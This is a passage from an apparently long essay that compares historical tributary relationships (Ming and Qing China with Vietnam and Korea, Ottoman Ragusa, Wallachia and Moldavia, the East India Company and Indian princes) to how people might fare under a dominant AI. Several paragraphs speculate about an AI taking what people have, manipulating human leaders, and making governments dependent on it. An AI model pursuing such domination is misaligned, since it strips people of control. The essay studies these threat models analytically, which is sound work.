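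Something similar happened in 1788–89, when the Qing sent an expedition to restore a Lê king against a rebel, Nguyễn Huệ. Nguyễn Huệ drove the Chinese troops back across the Red River and then sent apologies and tribute. Having won, he gave up little by submitting, and his submission allowed the emperor to stop fighting without admitting defeat. Submission also did little to limit what a Vietnamese ruler called himself. Andornino notes that Vietnamese monarchs signed as kings when they wrote to China and as emperors when they addressed their own subjects or other South-East Asian rulers.

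In terms of the bargaining model, Lê Lợi made direct rule so difficult that the Ming preferred tribute to another war. People could not resist a dominant AI in this way. Korea after 1637 is the closer comparison, since the Qing had beaten it within weeks and could presumably have done so again. Korea's self-government depended on the Qing continuing to prefer it to occupation.

### Tribute as a game

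Zhou Fangyin, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, tries to explain this sort of restraint without assuming that either side was kind. In his *Equilibrium Analysis of the Tributary System* (2011), China chooses between conciliation and a punitive expedition, while its neighbour chooses between submission and harassment, such as border raids. *China Is Capitalizing on the West's Mayhem* (The National Interest, 2019) summarises the result as an equilibrium of conciliation and submission. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so the arrangement needs no higher authority to enforce it.

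The payoffs below are illustrative and are not Zhou's. Suppose that the neighbour moves first and China responds.

| | China conciliates | China sends an expedition |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour submits | China 3, neighbour 3 | China 1, neighbour 0 |
| Neighbour harasses | China 0, neighbour 4 | China 1, neighbour 1 |

If the neighbour raids, China gets 0 by putting up with it and 1 by sending an army, so it sends the army and the neighbour gets 1. If the neighbour submits, China gets 3 by conciliating and 1 by attacking, so it conciliates and the neighbour gets 3. The neighbour therefore submits. It would get 4 from raiding if China did nothing, so the peace depends on China being ready to fight if the neighbour raids and willing to conciliate if it submits.

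If a rebellion at home lowers China's payoff from any expedition by 2, punishing a raider is worth −1 to China. China would then rather tolerate the raids, and the neighbour does better by raiding. Such shifts can make tribute and conflict alternate. In one of Zhou's cases, Burmese rulers raided the Yunnan border, sent tribute when China was strong and their own resources were running low, and later resumed raiding.

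The historian Song Nianshen criticised the model at length in *'Tributary' from a Multilateral and Multilayered Perspective* (2012). He argues that it explains how conflicts start and finish better than it explains the long peace between them. He attributes that peace largely to the exchange of goods and ideas, such as silver, copper, Buddhism and Confucianism. Japan sent China no official tribute from the mid-sixteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, yet merchants and monks kept relations between the two fairly stable. Zhou's game does not account for such a relationship.

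He also objects that Zhou looks only at China and one neighbour at a time and leaves out politics inside each country. The Qianlong emperor reacted to Burmese raids in the 1760s much more aggressively than earlier rulers had. Song Nianshen attributes this to a reform by Qianlong's father, who had replaced native chieftains in the south-west with appointed officials, so the raids now struck land that Beijing governed directly. One could represent this in the game by changing China's payoffs, but the explanation would then come from the reform rather than from the game.

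Song Nianshen's criticism of the Korean evidence is more damaging. Zhou treats the overthrow of the Korean king Kwanghaegun in 1623 as a punishment for failing to support the Ming against the Manchus, and as a warning to later kings. Song replies that a rival faction at court removed him for its own reasons. The official record of the coup does not mention the Ming, and the edict that Zhou quotes also contains accusations that the king murdered his brothers and overtaxed the people. If Song is right, the case doesn't show that a neighbour was punished for disloyalty. Kim objects instead that explaining tribute purely by strategy leaves a system "without soul".

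The part of Zhou's model that matters most for restraint is its assumption that China is the stronger side and, while its government is stable, has defensive aims. If conquering a submissive neighbour were instead worth 4 to China, China would attack whatever the neighbour did. The neighbour would get 0 by submitting and 1 by resisting, so it would resist. Yongle's invasion of Vietnam looks more like this version of the game. A dominant AI would be in the same position as China in this version if it could easily take what people had and had a use for it, and people would gain nothing by submitting.

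### Shared rank or superior power

Scholars disagree about why China's aims were so often defensive. The political scientist David Kang thinks that China and its closest neighbours agreed on who ranked above whom, and that this agreement kept the peace. In *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia*, Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016) attribute the stability to a hierarchy that its members accepted in Confucian terms, not simply to unequal power. This explanation is close to Lake's idea of authority but gives more weight to culture and less to the exchange of services.

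The later study by Kang, Nguyen and colleagues looks at the weaker side. They coded every violent incident between 1365 and 1789 in a history that the Vietnamese court commissioned in 1859, recording who took part and what kind of conflict it was. (Their title runs to 1841, but the Vietnamese data stop at 1789.)

| Type of conflict | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate war | 69 | 24.7% |
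| Border skirmish | 18 | 6.5% |
| Internal revolt | 100 | 35.8% |
| Contest over who ruled | 89 | 31.9% |
| Conflict not involving a Vietnamese dynasty | 3 | 1.1% |
| Total | 279 | 100% |

Most of the interstate war dates from the Ming occupation. The study's table lists 39 years with interstate war out of 424, though its introduction gives 27. The Chinese state accounts for 47 of the 560 appearances by participants, fewer than rebel groups inside Vietnam. Vietnamese rulers built few defences against China and moved troops mainly to prevent fights among their own elite. They did not ally with Champa, the kingdom to their south, to balance China's power, and both kingdoms asked China to settle their quarrels. The missions continued, with 74 under the Ming and 42 under the Qing up to 1839, or roughly one every four years.

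These figures show that Vietnamese rulers spent more time on rebels than on China, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the peace. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test whether hierarchy reduced war, because China and Vietnam were in a hierarchical relationship throughout the period. A court that thought resistance hopeless might also have built few forts. Some of Vietnam's deference was a response to military threat. In 1540 the Ming massed 100,000 men on the border to settle a dispute over which of two Vietnamese dynasties was legitimate. Mạc Đăng Dung, who headed one of them, crawled across bareheaded with forty officials and gave up a small piece of territory. The study counts this as a minor intervention because the army never crossed the border.

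Another political scientist, Yuan-kang Wang, explains the whole pattern by power. In 2013 work discussed by Solovyov, Wang describes Confucian language as a mask over a crude relationship between strong and weak, and argues that diplomatic equality became possible when power was roughly equal. His strongest evidence is the Song dynasty, which ruled most of China from 960. In 1005 the Song made peace as an equal with the Liao empire to its north and agreed to send it silver and silk every year. In the twelfth century, after the Jurchens' Jin empire had conquered northern China, the Song emperor accepted the status of a Jin vassal, although Confucian ideas about civilised and barbarian peoples would have ranked the Song above the Jin. Kang could still reply that both sides kept using the forms of lord and vassal, so power decided who held each position but did not create the positions.

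Korea allows a fairer comparison of the two explanations because it was a vassal first of the Ming, whom its officials regarded as the centre of civilisation, and then of the Manchus, whom they regarded as barbarians. The political scientist Ji-Young Lee argues that if Korea had complied only out of fear or interest, it would have accepted the rising Manchus earlier. Instead, it defied them and suffered two invasions. Korea's defiance is good evidence that beliefs about rank affected what Koreans did.

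Later events support Wang. After its defeat, Korea paid tribute to the Qing for more than 250 years, although its envoys compared the Manchus to pigs and dogs and its scholars went on using Ming dates in private. In 1704 the Korean court built an altar to a Ming emperor in the palace grounds. Korea had sent the Ming extra missions, but it sent the Qing as few as it could. Because Korea did not respect the Qing, it showed them less goodwill, but they still let it govern itself. This is mildly encouraging for a comparison with AI, since it suggests that a dominant party may leave a subordinate alone even if the subordinate does not approve of it. It also means that the Qing did not depend on Korea's approval, so they had less reason to earn it through restraint than Lake's theory supposes.

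Kang himself says the peace held only among the major states, a qualification Hui quotes in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*. Kang counts only two large wars among China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam between 1368 and 1841, but Song Nianshen objects that this count leaves out wars within those countries and wars with anyone else. Shu points out that China's tributaries in South-East Asia fought one another for centuries. Vietnam kept taking territory from Champa while both sent tribute to Beijing.

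### How a rival's arrival ended Korean autonomy

In 1866 a French squadron attacked Korea after the Koreans had executed French missionaries, and in 1871 an American squadron attacked after the Koreans had destroyed an American ship. Both governments asked Beijing whether it was responsible for its tributary. Qing officials answered that Korea was subordinate to China but managed its own government and laws. This accurately described two centuries of practice and spared the Qing liability for Korea's actions, but it also gave other powers grounds for treating Korea as independent. Japan's 1876 treaty with Korea described Korea as an autonomous state with the same sovereign rights as Japan.

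Three years later Japan annexed the Ryukyu Islands, another Qing tributary. Chinese officials began to worry that Japan or Russia would take Korea, which lay close to Manchuria and the sea route to Beijing. In 1880 Huang Zunxian, a diplomat at the Qing embassy in Tokyo, wrote a strategy for the Korean court. Solovyov summarises its advice as staying close to China, building ties with Japan, allying with the United States and strengthening the country at home, all to keep Russia out. Although the Qing had recently disclaimed responsibility for Korea's foreign affairs, the Qing statesman Li Hongzhang then negotiated Korea's first treaty with the United States, largely on Korea's behalf.

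Unpaid soldiers in Seoul mutinied in July 1882, attacked the Japanese legation and brought the king's father back to power. The Qing sent about 3,000 men before Japan could use the riot as a pretext to intervene, seized the king's father and held him in China for three years. New trade rules described Korea as a dependency and gave Chinese merchants there the protection of Chinese law. In 1884 Korean reformers seized the palace with the help of Japanese guards, and a Chinese officer, Yuan Shikai, drove them out after three days. China and Japan agreed in 1885 to withdraw their troops, but Yuan returned that autumn, aged 26, as China's resident in Seoul and stayed until 1894.

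Yuan interfered more than any Ming or Qing envoy had for two centuries. He put Korea's telegraph under Chinese control, obstructed foreign loans and proposed deposing the king. When Korea sent a minister to Washington, Yuan insisted that the minister defer to his Chinese counterpart. The minister did not, and Yuan pressed the Korean court until it recalled him. Because no one had written down which powers a tributary could keep, the Qing could present all of this as an old right.

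In 1885 Yu Kilchun, a Korean who had studied in Japan and the United States, proposed that several powers, led by China, guarantee Korea's neutrality by treaty. Solovyov observes that the plan would have ended China's exclusive position as suzerain but left it with much of the burden of defending Korea. The powers did not take up the idea.

Rivalry had the opposite effect in the Pacific island states, where China's interest helped Palau get better terms from Washington. The difference may be that the islands lie far from both powers, which were competing mainly with money. Korea was next to China and a short voyage from Japan, and either country could land troops there within days. Both also had allies among the factions in Seoul, so a gain at court by one could look to the other like a military threat. So a second powerful AI might not give people under a dominant AI an exit option. If the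 second could use human governments, or the chips and power stations in their territory, against the first, the first might begin to closely supervise people it had previously ignored.

In 1894 Korea's king asked China for troops to help put down a peasant uprising. Japan sent a larger force uninvited, seized the royal palace and went to war with China. Japan won, and in the Treaty of Shimonoseki of April 1895 the Qing recognised Korea's full independence and gave up its tribute. Korea had little means of defending that independence. Japanese agents and their accomplices murdered the queen, and in February 1896 the king took shelter in the Russian legation, where he stayed for a year. By the time Japan defeated Russia in 1905, Britain and the United States had accepted Japanese control of Korea, so the king had no protector left. That November Japan imposed a protectorate and took over Korea's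 foreign relations. In 1907 it forced the king to abdicate and disbanded his army. In August 1910 it annexed the country and abolished the Korean government, which none of Korea's Chinese suzerains had done since 1392.

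## The Ottoman tributaries: Ragusa compared with Wallachia and Moldavia

The Ottoman sultans took tribute from several Christian states at once and allowed them very different amounts of autonomy. Ragusa, a merchant republic on the Adriatic (now Dubrovnik, Croatia), kept its senate, its laws and its trade until France abolished it in 1808. Wallachia and Moldavia, two principalities north of the lower Danube, now mostly in Romania, lost the right to choose their own princes in the 1710s and recovered it only after 1821. All three paid tribute to the same sultans, so most of the difference has to come from the tributaries themselves and their surroundings.

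### A grant from the sultan

Ragusa's rights came from an *ahdname*, a charter in which the sultan swore to protect a community in return for tribute and loyalty. It was a grant, so each new sultan had to renew it, and he could withdraw it if he decided the tributary had broken faith. Murad II issued Ragusa's first charter in 1430. Biegman's *Ragusan Spying for the Ottoman Empire* lists the main terms in their later form. The sultan guaranteed the republic's territory and let its merchants trade throughout the empire at exceptionally low customs duties. Ottoman officials could not keep foreign merchants out of Ragusa's port, even those from countries at war with the sultan.

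The two sides never agreed on Ragusa's status under the charter. Ragusa's government claimed that the republic was independent and was paying for peace and trading privileges. Ottoman documents often classed Ragusans among the sultan's subjects, although they paid no individual poll tax. Kunčević (2013), in *Janus-faced Sovereignty*, considers the two readings irreconcilable and thinks it anachronistic to ask whether the republic was legally dependent or independent.

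Wallachia and Moldavia had much less in writing than Ragusa. According to Mayuzumi's *The Appearance of Vassal States and “Suzerainty” in the Ottoman Empire*, only one charter from before the seventeenth century survives, a short Moldavian one of about 1480 that specifies no concrete rights or duties. Mayuzumi suspects that full treaties never existed, because the sultan had no need to negotiate with countries he had already beaten. The principalities' obligations grew out of separate orders that became custom. Ottoman officials called the princes *voyvoda*, a title they also gave to tax collectors, and sometimes addressed them as "my servant".

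### What Ragusa paid and what it offered

After the Ottomans cut off its trade, Ragusa agreed in 1442 to send the sultan silverware worth 1,000 gold ducats a year. Miović (2020), in *Dragomano nostro della Porta*, follows the later payments. The republic paid 1,500 ducats in 1458, when it became a regular tributary. Mehmed II then kept raising the sum while he considered whether to annex the city. Under his successor, who came to the throne in 1481, the tribute settled at 12,500 ducats. Ragusa paid this every year until 1678, and every third year from the early eighteenth century until 1808.

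Ragusa had only a few hundred soldiers and could not have stopped an Ottoman army. Kunčević (2025), in *O njegovanju (ne)ovisnosti*, argues that the great powers spared it because it was more useful to them as an independent state. Its most important service was probably supplying news. Ragusan merchants and consuls sent reports from ports across the Mediterranean, and the senate passed them on to both the Ottomans and their rivals. On 17 September 1556 it voted to tell the Spanish viceroy of Naples that an Ottoman fleet had reached Lepanto, and then to tell the sultan about the viceroy's preparations for war. Biegman prints six orders issued by sultans between 1541 and 1571 that acknowledge such reports and ask for more. The Ottomans knew that information also went the other way, and in a 1591 order to the governor of Bosnia they complained of the many spies who travelled with Ragusan envoys.

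The republic also arranged prisoner exchanges, including one of 33 Ottomans for 39 Christians in 1575. It carried goods between empires that were short of merchants of their own, and it could keep trading when they fought because it formally stayed out of every European war for about 350 years. Ragusan ships nonetheless served on both sides at the siege of Malta in 1565.

Much of this depended on Christian rulers treating Ragusa as a neutral state. If the city had had an Ottoman governor, Spain would hardly have sent it secrets or given its merchants privileges in southern Italy. The sultan could have seized the warehouses, but he would have lost most of the services. People under a dominant AI would be safer if they could provide something that the AI would spoil by taking it over. The closest counterpart might be acting as trusted neutrals between rival AIs, but a single dominant AI would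 have no use for that.

### Several patrons and imperfect protection

Besides the sultan, Ragusa had two regular patrons, the king of Spain and the pope. Kunčević describes how it used each against the others. It could refuse one patron's request by pleading fear of another. In 1588, for example, its envoy was to tell the pope that the church reforms he wanted would provoke the Ottomans to destroy the city. Ragusa could also bring other states into a dispute. When Venice claimed the nearby islet of Lokrum in 1631, Ragusa's senate wrote more than twenty appeals to European courts and ambassadors within four days.

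Often the other patrons protected Ragusa without having to act. In 1617, according to the Spanish ambassador in Venice, some Venetian nobles warned that attacking Ragusa would anger Spain, the sultan and perhaps the pope. Others replied that the sultan would calm down if Venice offered him double Ragusa's tribute. The cautious nobles prevailed, but the reply shows why Ragusa could not rely on tribute alone, since a conqueror could pay it too.

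The Ottomans were slow to provide the protection they had promised. In 1631 the governor of Bosnia, Abaza Mehmed Pasha, let his soldiers plunder Ragusan villages and held two noblemen until he received 10,000 silver thalers. Miović recounts in *From Tears to Poison* how Ragusa's ambassadors went round the viziers in Istanbul, weeping and handing out money, until the Ottoman government recalled the governor. Ragusa had saved money by paying its tribute in silver at an outdated exchange rate, giving 18,750 thalers for 12,500 ducats when the true equivalent was 25,000. Now that it needed Ottoman help and the treasurer was angry, the ambassadors began borrowing to make up the difference.

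Several seventeenth-century writers called Ragusa's liberty false or merely apparent because it depended on the goodwill of others. This was an early form of the republican argument about non-domination, and it had some force. An eighteenth-century French consul was kinder, writing that Ragusa "acknowledges more than one master, so as not to obey any". Kunčević doubts that the city survived mainly because of brilliant diplomats, as historians have traditionally claimed. Most foreigners mocked its diplomacy, and it is hard to believe that so small a place produced exceptional envoys for centuries. He thinks the city's usefulness came partly from luck and from what the great powers happened to need.

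### Thrones for sale in Wallachia and Moldavia

Wallachia first paid tribute in 1395, and Moldavia began in 1456 at 2,000 gold coins a year. For decades both paid to avoid attack and stopped when they thought they could. Paying tribute sometimes brought Ottoman help as well. Mapping Eastern Europe's *The Ottoman Empire and the North-Danubian Principalities* describes how Moldavia's prince resumed tribute in 1486 and received Ottoman troops against a Polish invasion in 1497. Resistance became much harder under Süleyman I, who crushed Hungary, Wallachia's main ally, in 1526 and forced Moldavia to submit in 1538.

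Both countries kept their own institutions, and at first their landowning nobles, the boyars, chose a prince whom the sultan then confirmed. But the sultan's demands increased. Mayuzumi reports that from about 1540 the principalities had to sell food to Istanbul before other buyers, at official prices below the market price. They also owed men and materials for Ottoman campaigns. By the 1570s Moldavia's tribute was about 35,000 ducats, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare. The increase is more striking than the amount, because Moldavia was far larger than Ragusa.

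Claimants to the throne helped push payments up by promising the Ottomans more than their rivals did. In Radio Romania International's *Romanian Principalities’ Tribute to the Ottoman Porte* (2014), the historian Bogdan Murgescu explains that in the sixteenth century the money paid for the throne came to exceed the tribute and all other official dues. Much of it went to the sultan's family and senior officials personally. Murgescu says they collected more in bribes from the principalities than from provinces under Ottoman governors, which made autonomy "good business" for them.

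This gave the Ottomans a reason not to annex the two countries, but also a reason to change princes often. A prince who had borrowed to buy his throne had to recover the money from his subjects before someone outbid him. A dominant AI that chose which human leaders to support could set off similar bidding, with rivals for office offering it concessions that their citizens had never approved.

### Princes from Istanbul

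In 1711 the prince of Moldavia, Dimitrie Cantemir, made a secret treaty with Peter the Great of Russia and joined him in a war against the Ottomans. Few other Balkan Christians answered Peter's call for support, and Peter lost. Three years later the Ottomans beheaded Constantin Brâncoveanu and his four sons. Brâncoveanu had ruled Wallachia for 26 years and had also been in contact with Russia. In 1716 the Ottomans executed his successor for dealing with Austria.

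From then on the sultan appointed princes from Istanbul, starting with Moldavia in 1711 and Wallachia in 1716. Most came from the Phanariots, wealthy Greek Orthodox families named after the city's Phanar quarter. They had served the Ottoman government as interpreters, and it trusted them more than the boyars. Oncescu (2018) describes them as the Ottomans' instruments for controlling the principalities without formally abolishing their autonomy.

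Reigns became short. An older history, *The Phanariote Rule*, records that the two reigning princes exchanged thrones three times between 1730 and 1741, and that the Ottomans treated each move as a new nomination that the prince had to pay for. One of the two, Constantine Mavrocordatos, ruled Wallachia six times and Moldavia four times between 1730 and 1769, with an average reign of little more than two years. Mayuzumi writes that some Phanariots took more from the population than custom allowed, to recover their bribes quickly.

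The Phanariots' reputation may be worse than they deserved. Olaru (2019) traces the extremely negative picture of their rule to the nineteenth century, when Romanian elites were using nationalism as a political ideology. Wallachia and Moldavia also kept privileges that ordinary Ottoman provinces lacked. The Ottomans never surveyed the principalities' land for taxation, and the princes collected the taxes themselves (Yıldız 2025, *The 'Conquering' Soldier-Merchants of the Balkans*).

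Those privileges proved valuable when soldiers from Ottoman fortresses along the Danube began to settle in Wallachia. At Vidin, just across the river, the number of Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, rose from 60 in 1699 to 5,440 in 1750. Soldiers lent money to peasants and monasteries, then took their land when they could not repay. The boyars, priests and commoners complained to the sultan, and an official inquiry found at least 1,313 estates and animal enclosures in the west of the country. In 1760 the government demolished more than 900 of the settlers' buildings and expelled the owners. It returned 393 of the 450 estates that the settlers had held to the previous owners. Yıldız argues that the principalities' tributary status gave local people the leverage to obtain this. Local people could therefore still use the older terms against the sultan's soldiers, even after losing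 control of the throne.

### Three explanations for the difference

Ragusa's usefulness, choice of patrons and loyalty could each explain why it kept more autonomy than Wallachia and Moldavia. None is a simple explanation, because the principalities also had useful information and other possible patrons, and Ragusa was not always loyal.

| | Ragusa | Wallachia and Moldavia |
|---|---|---|
| Service as an intermediary | News, trade and prisoner exchanges | News about Russia, Austria, Poland and Prussia |
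| Rival patrons | Spain and the papacy, later Austria | Poland, later Russia and Austria |
| Wartime treaty with an enemy of the sultan | With Austria, 1684 | Moldavia's with Russia, 1711 |
| Terms afterwards | Tribute every third year | Princes appointed from Istanbul |

Usefulness works best as an explanation if it means services that required independence. *Rolul Principatelor Țara Românească și Moldova în politica externă otomană din timpul* (2022) shows that the Phanariot princes were also important informants, but they could send news to Istanbul even though the sultan could dismiss them at will. The principalities otherwise contributed mainly food and money, and the sultan could get more of both by choosing the prince, whereas closer control of Ragusa would have made it less useful.

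Rival patrons had mixed effects. Wasiucionek (2016) describes intermittent rivalry between Poland and the Ottomans over Moldavia from 1595 to 1711, during which Moldavian princes tried to manoeuvre between the two. The rivalry did not prevent Moldavia's later loss of autonomy, which Russia's approach helped to bring about. Spain's military protection of Ragusa remained theoretical, in Kunčević's judgement, although its diplomatic support mattered a great deal. The sultan had less to fear from Ragusa's western patrons than from a Moldavian prince with a second patron, because Russia could march an army into Moldavia.

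The timing strongly supports the third explanation, since appointed princes arrived immediately after Cantemir's defection. But Ragusa also nominally changed sides in 1684, a year after the Ottomans failed to take Vienna, by signing a treaty of protection with their enemy, the Habsburg emperor Leopold I. After the war, it returned to paying tribute, on easier terms than before. The principalities had also rebelled before without permanently losing their native princes. Michael the Brave of Wallachia fought the Ottomans in the 1590s, and native princes continued to rule for another century. A tributary seems to have lost its autonomy when its disloyalty could bring a strong enemy army to the Danube. Replacing the princes did not remove that danger, since even the Phanariot princes cooperated with Russia when it invaded in 1769.

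The form of government probably mattered as well. Kunčević, in *Another most serene republic*, counts about four hundred years without a riot or rebellion in the city of Ragusa. A closed group of noble families ruled through the senate, and the head of state, the rector, served for a single month. Ragusa had no throne that an ambitious nobleman could buy in Istanbul. In Wallachia and Moldavia, one office held most of the power and several families wanted it, so the Ottomans could always find someone willing to take it on worse terms.

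### Russian protection and the end of the Crimean Khanate

Russia defeated the Ottomans in the war of 1768–1774 and occupied Wallachia and Moldavia. Prussia and Austria, which feared Russian expansion, pressed Russia to give them back. In exchange, Russia obtained ten provisions about the principalities in the peace treaty of Küçük Kaynarca. They would send tribute every two years and could keep representatives in Istanbul, and Russian diplomats could speak on their behalf. According to Mayuzumi's summary, Russia had asked in its draft for payment every three years, "as in the case of the Republic of Ragusa".

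The terms became more precise after that. The sultan issued an edict in 1776 that fixed the amounts of tribute and gifts, and agreements with Russia and Austria in 1784 made them internationally binding. An edict of 1802 set the princes' terms at seven years and gave Russia a say in their appointment and dismissal. After centuries of custom, the principalities had detailed written rights, but they had them because Russia was strong enough to insist. The sultan dismissed both princes in August 1806, and Russia sent in troops that November. The war ended in 1812 with Russia annexing the eastern half of Moldavia. Native princes ruled again from 1822, after a Greek uprising led by a Phanariot had destroyed the Ottomans' remaining trust in Phanariot families.

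The Crimean Khanate, a Muslim state on the Black Sea, fared worse. It had been an Ottoman vassal since the 1470s, until the treaty of 1774 declared it independent and left the sultan only religious authority. Russia kept fortresses on the peninsula, put its own candidate on the throne in 1777 and suppressed the revolts against him. Like Korea after 1895, the khanate had lost its suzerain without gaining the means to defend itself, and Catherine the Great annexed it in 1783.

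## British India's princely states, Sikkim and Bhutan

The East India Company, an English trading corporation with its own troops, became the master of the Mughal emperor it formally served. The emperor, Shah Alam II, claimed authority over most of the Indian subcontinent but had almost no army. In August 1765, ten months after the Company defeated him and his allies, he appointed it to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds* lists the grant under 12 August and, a week later, an agreement guaranteeing the emperor 26 lakh (2.6 million) rupees a year.

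The Company was now formally one of the emperor's officials, but it collected the taxes, so it could pay soldiers and he could not. It stopped his payments in the early 1770s, after he had moved to Delhi under the protection of the Marathas, a rival Indian power. In 1803 it captured Delhi and put him on a pension. It kept striking coins in his name until 1835. When Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, they proclaimed his grandson, Bahadur Shah II, as their leader. The British retook Delhi, convicted him of rebellion even though he was formally the Company's sovereign under the 1765 arrangement, and exiled him to Burma.

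*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of control that could take this form, with governments keeping every title and ceremony after coming to depend on AI systems to collect their taxes. The emperor's example suggests that formal supremacy is of little use to a party that has handed over its income.

### A protector that set its own price

The Company controlled many other Indian rulers through treaties called *subsidiary alliances*. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, used them systematically, starting with Hyderabad, a large state in southern India. Under the central clause, the Company promised to defend the prince and stationed troops in his territory at his expense. Another clause placed a British Resident at his court, who was formally a diplomat but also made sure that the prince kept to the alliance. The prince agreed to deal with other states only through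 the Company and to dismiss other Europeans, in particular French officers who might have trained an army for him.

Each clause made the others harder to escape. A prince who paid for the Company's troops had less money for his own, and without foreign relations he could not look for another protector. Wellesley said in 1801 that he wanted to make the Indian states too dependent to form "any confederacy hazardous to the security of the British empire".

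The cost of the troops often led to a loss of land. The best-documented case is Awadh (then spelt Oude), a rich state of about six million people next to Bengal. In May 1806 James Paull, a member of Parliament and former merchant in Awadh, charged Wellesley with high crimes and misdemeanours. His charge, printed in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, goes through Awadh's treaties one by one.

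| Treaty | What the nawab of Awadh paid each year | What the Company promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | £315,000, if he kept a brigade for the whole year | To demand no more for it |
| 1775 | £390,000, on the same basis | To ask for nothing new during his lifetime |
| 1781 | £427,500 | To withdraw extra troops it had added |
| 1787 | £600,000, including pensions and the Resident's costs | Not to interfere in his government |
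| 1798 | £950,000, including pensions | To leave him full authority over his troops and subjects |
| 1801 | Half his territory, with revenue of about £1.68 million | To guarantee the other half if he governed it as British officers advised |

Paull judges Wellesley's motives as an accuser would, but the sequence of treaties is revealing even without his judgment. In 1798 the Company had just put the nawab, Saadat Ali, on the throne and charged him 12 lakh rupees for doing so. According to Paull, he fell behind with a monthly payment only once and soon made it up. Wellesley still pressed him to disband most of his army, moved more Company troops into Awadh and billed him for them. When Saadat Ali protested that he could not pay, Wellesley treated this as proof that the subsidy was unsafe and demanded land instead. Saadat Ali offered to abdicate in favour of his son, but withdrew the offer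 when Wellesley proposed to exclude the whole family and take over the country.

Hyderabad gave up land more quickly. In 1800 its ruler, the Nizam, surrendered everything he had gained from the partition of Mysore a year earlier, and in return the Company enlarged its force in Hyderabad to 10,000 men, according to the manuscript essay *The Marquess Wellesley K.G. in India 1798-1805*. This ended the arguments over payment, but the Nizam could no longer save money by dismissing the troops.

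When Paull brought his charge, another member objected that European ideas about treaties did not apply in India, because the only power there was the power of the sword. Charles James Fox, the foreign secretary, drew the opposite conclusion and said the British should be bound by their agreements "the more closely, the more it was in their power to break them". The nawab had no means of enforcing this moral rule. The Commons voted in Wellesley's favour in 1808.

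The nawab's position was weak because his protector also decided how much protection he needed. People who relied on a dominant AI to defend them, for example against other AIs, would have the same problem. They could not easily judge whether a threat was real, and they would have let their own defences decay.

### Lapse, rebellion and the promise of 1858

By 1818 the East India Company had no serious rival in most of India. Its treaties still left hundreds of princes in charge of their own courts, taxes and police. The highest-ranking states could sentence their subjects to death, while the lowest could hear only small civil cases. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, finds that annual tribute ranged from nothing to 28% of a state's revenue.

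Lord Dalhousie, who became governor-general in 1848, found a way to annex states without a war. Indian rulers without sons commonly adopted an heir, and earlier governors had usually recognised the adoption. Between 1836 and 1847, fifteen rulers in Iyer's data died without a natural heir, and the Company annexed only one of their states. Dalhousie announced that in such cases the territory should normally "lapse" to the Company. Eight rulers died without natural heirs while he was in office. He recommended annexing all eight of their states and permanently gained four: Satara (which the British had created in 1818), Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur.

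Awadh had natural heirs, so Dalhousie could not use the doctrine of lapse. He annexed it in February 1856 on the ground of misrule, despite its ninety years of loyalty to the Company. The subsidiary alliance had probably contributed to the misrule, because a ruler protected by British troops had less reason to fear that his subjects would overthrow him.

In May 1857 soldiers of the Company's Bengal Army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Many of the soldiers came from Awadh, which became a centre of the fighting. The widowed queen of Jhansi also led troops against the British. Annexation was not the only cause. Iyer notes that historians still disagree over whether the revolt was a planned war of independence, a defence of religion or a dispute about pay and promotion. Punjab, which Dalhousie had annexed in 1849 after a war, stayed mostly quiet and supplied troops to suppress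 the revolt.

The British government took over the Company's territories in 1858. In a proclamation to the princes, Queen Victoria accepted all the Company's treaties with them and declared, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions." British officials then sent the princes written guarantees that they could adopt heirs. Aitchison lists several dated March 1862, including one for the ruler of Cooch Behar and one for the tributary chiefs of Orissa.

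Within India, Britain kept this promise for almost ninety years. Iyer finds only one modern district that passed from a prince to Britain after 1857, and its ruler exchanged it for other land. Twelve rulers in her data died without natural heirs between 1858 and 1884, and Britain annexed none of their states. In 1881 it returned Mysore, which British officials had governed for fifty years, to an adopted prince. When the ruling family's supporters in Manipur killed several British officials in 1891, Britain executed the leaders but still did not annex the state. It put a child from another branch of the family on the throne.

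### Why Britain kept its promise

At first, Britain kept the princely states partly out of gratitude. Many princes had sent troops to help the British in 1857 or sheltered Europeans. In 1860 Britain cancelled the Nizam of Hyderabad's debt of 50 lakh rupees and returned some of the districts it had taken from him, as *A Collection of Treaties Engagements and Sanads* records. But gratitude is unlikely to have lasted until 1947, and Dalhousie had shown Awadh little of it when he annexed the state in 1856.

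A more durable reason was that Britain ruled India with a largely Indian army. The rebellion had shown that soldiers might turn on their employer if it kept removing rulers, and that friendly princes could stop a revolt from spreading. Because the proclamation was addressed to all the princes, breaking its promises to one would have alarmed hundreds of others. From the early twentieth century, the princes were also useful allies against the nationalist movement in British India.

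The British also had less to gain from annexation than before. Iyer's comparison suggests that they already had the better farmland. Districts under British rule averaged about 1,500 mm of rain a year, compared with about 1,080 mm in the princes' districts, which also had more barren or rocky land. Britain controlled the states' defence and foreign relations, and it could remove a prince without abolishing his state, so the promise protected the states far better than the princes. Between 1858 and 1947, Britain deposed at least one ruler in 21 of the 71 states in Iyer's main sample, usually replacing him with a relative. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, forced fifteen rulers to abdicate or temporarily took away their powers.

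Britain continued to annex territory outside the system of allied princes. Aitchison lists proclamations of 1864 and 1866 annexing the Duars, a strip of lowland belonging to Bhutan, and Britain took the rest of Burma in 1886. A war with either Bhutan or Burma posed little danger to British rule in India. This supports the view that Britain kept its promise to the princes mainly where breaking it might have been dangerous. A dominant AI that didn't rely on human soldiers or officials would not face the danger that made Britain cautious.

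### Did people live better under a prince?

A state can keep its autonomy without its people benefiting from it. Iyer compares places that Britain governed directly with places it left to princes. In a simple comparison, the directly ruled districts had more irrigation and higher crop yields after independence, but Britain had chosen which places to annex, so the difference could reflect the quality of the land it picked.

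Dalhousie's policy offers a way round the problem. Whether a ruler died without a son between 1848 and 1856 was largely a matter of luck, but it strongly affected whether Britain annexed his state. Iyer uses these deaths as an *instrument*, a source of variation in direct rule that should affect schools or roads a century later only through direct rule itself. She excludes areas annexed before 1848.

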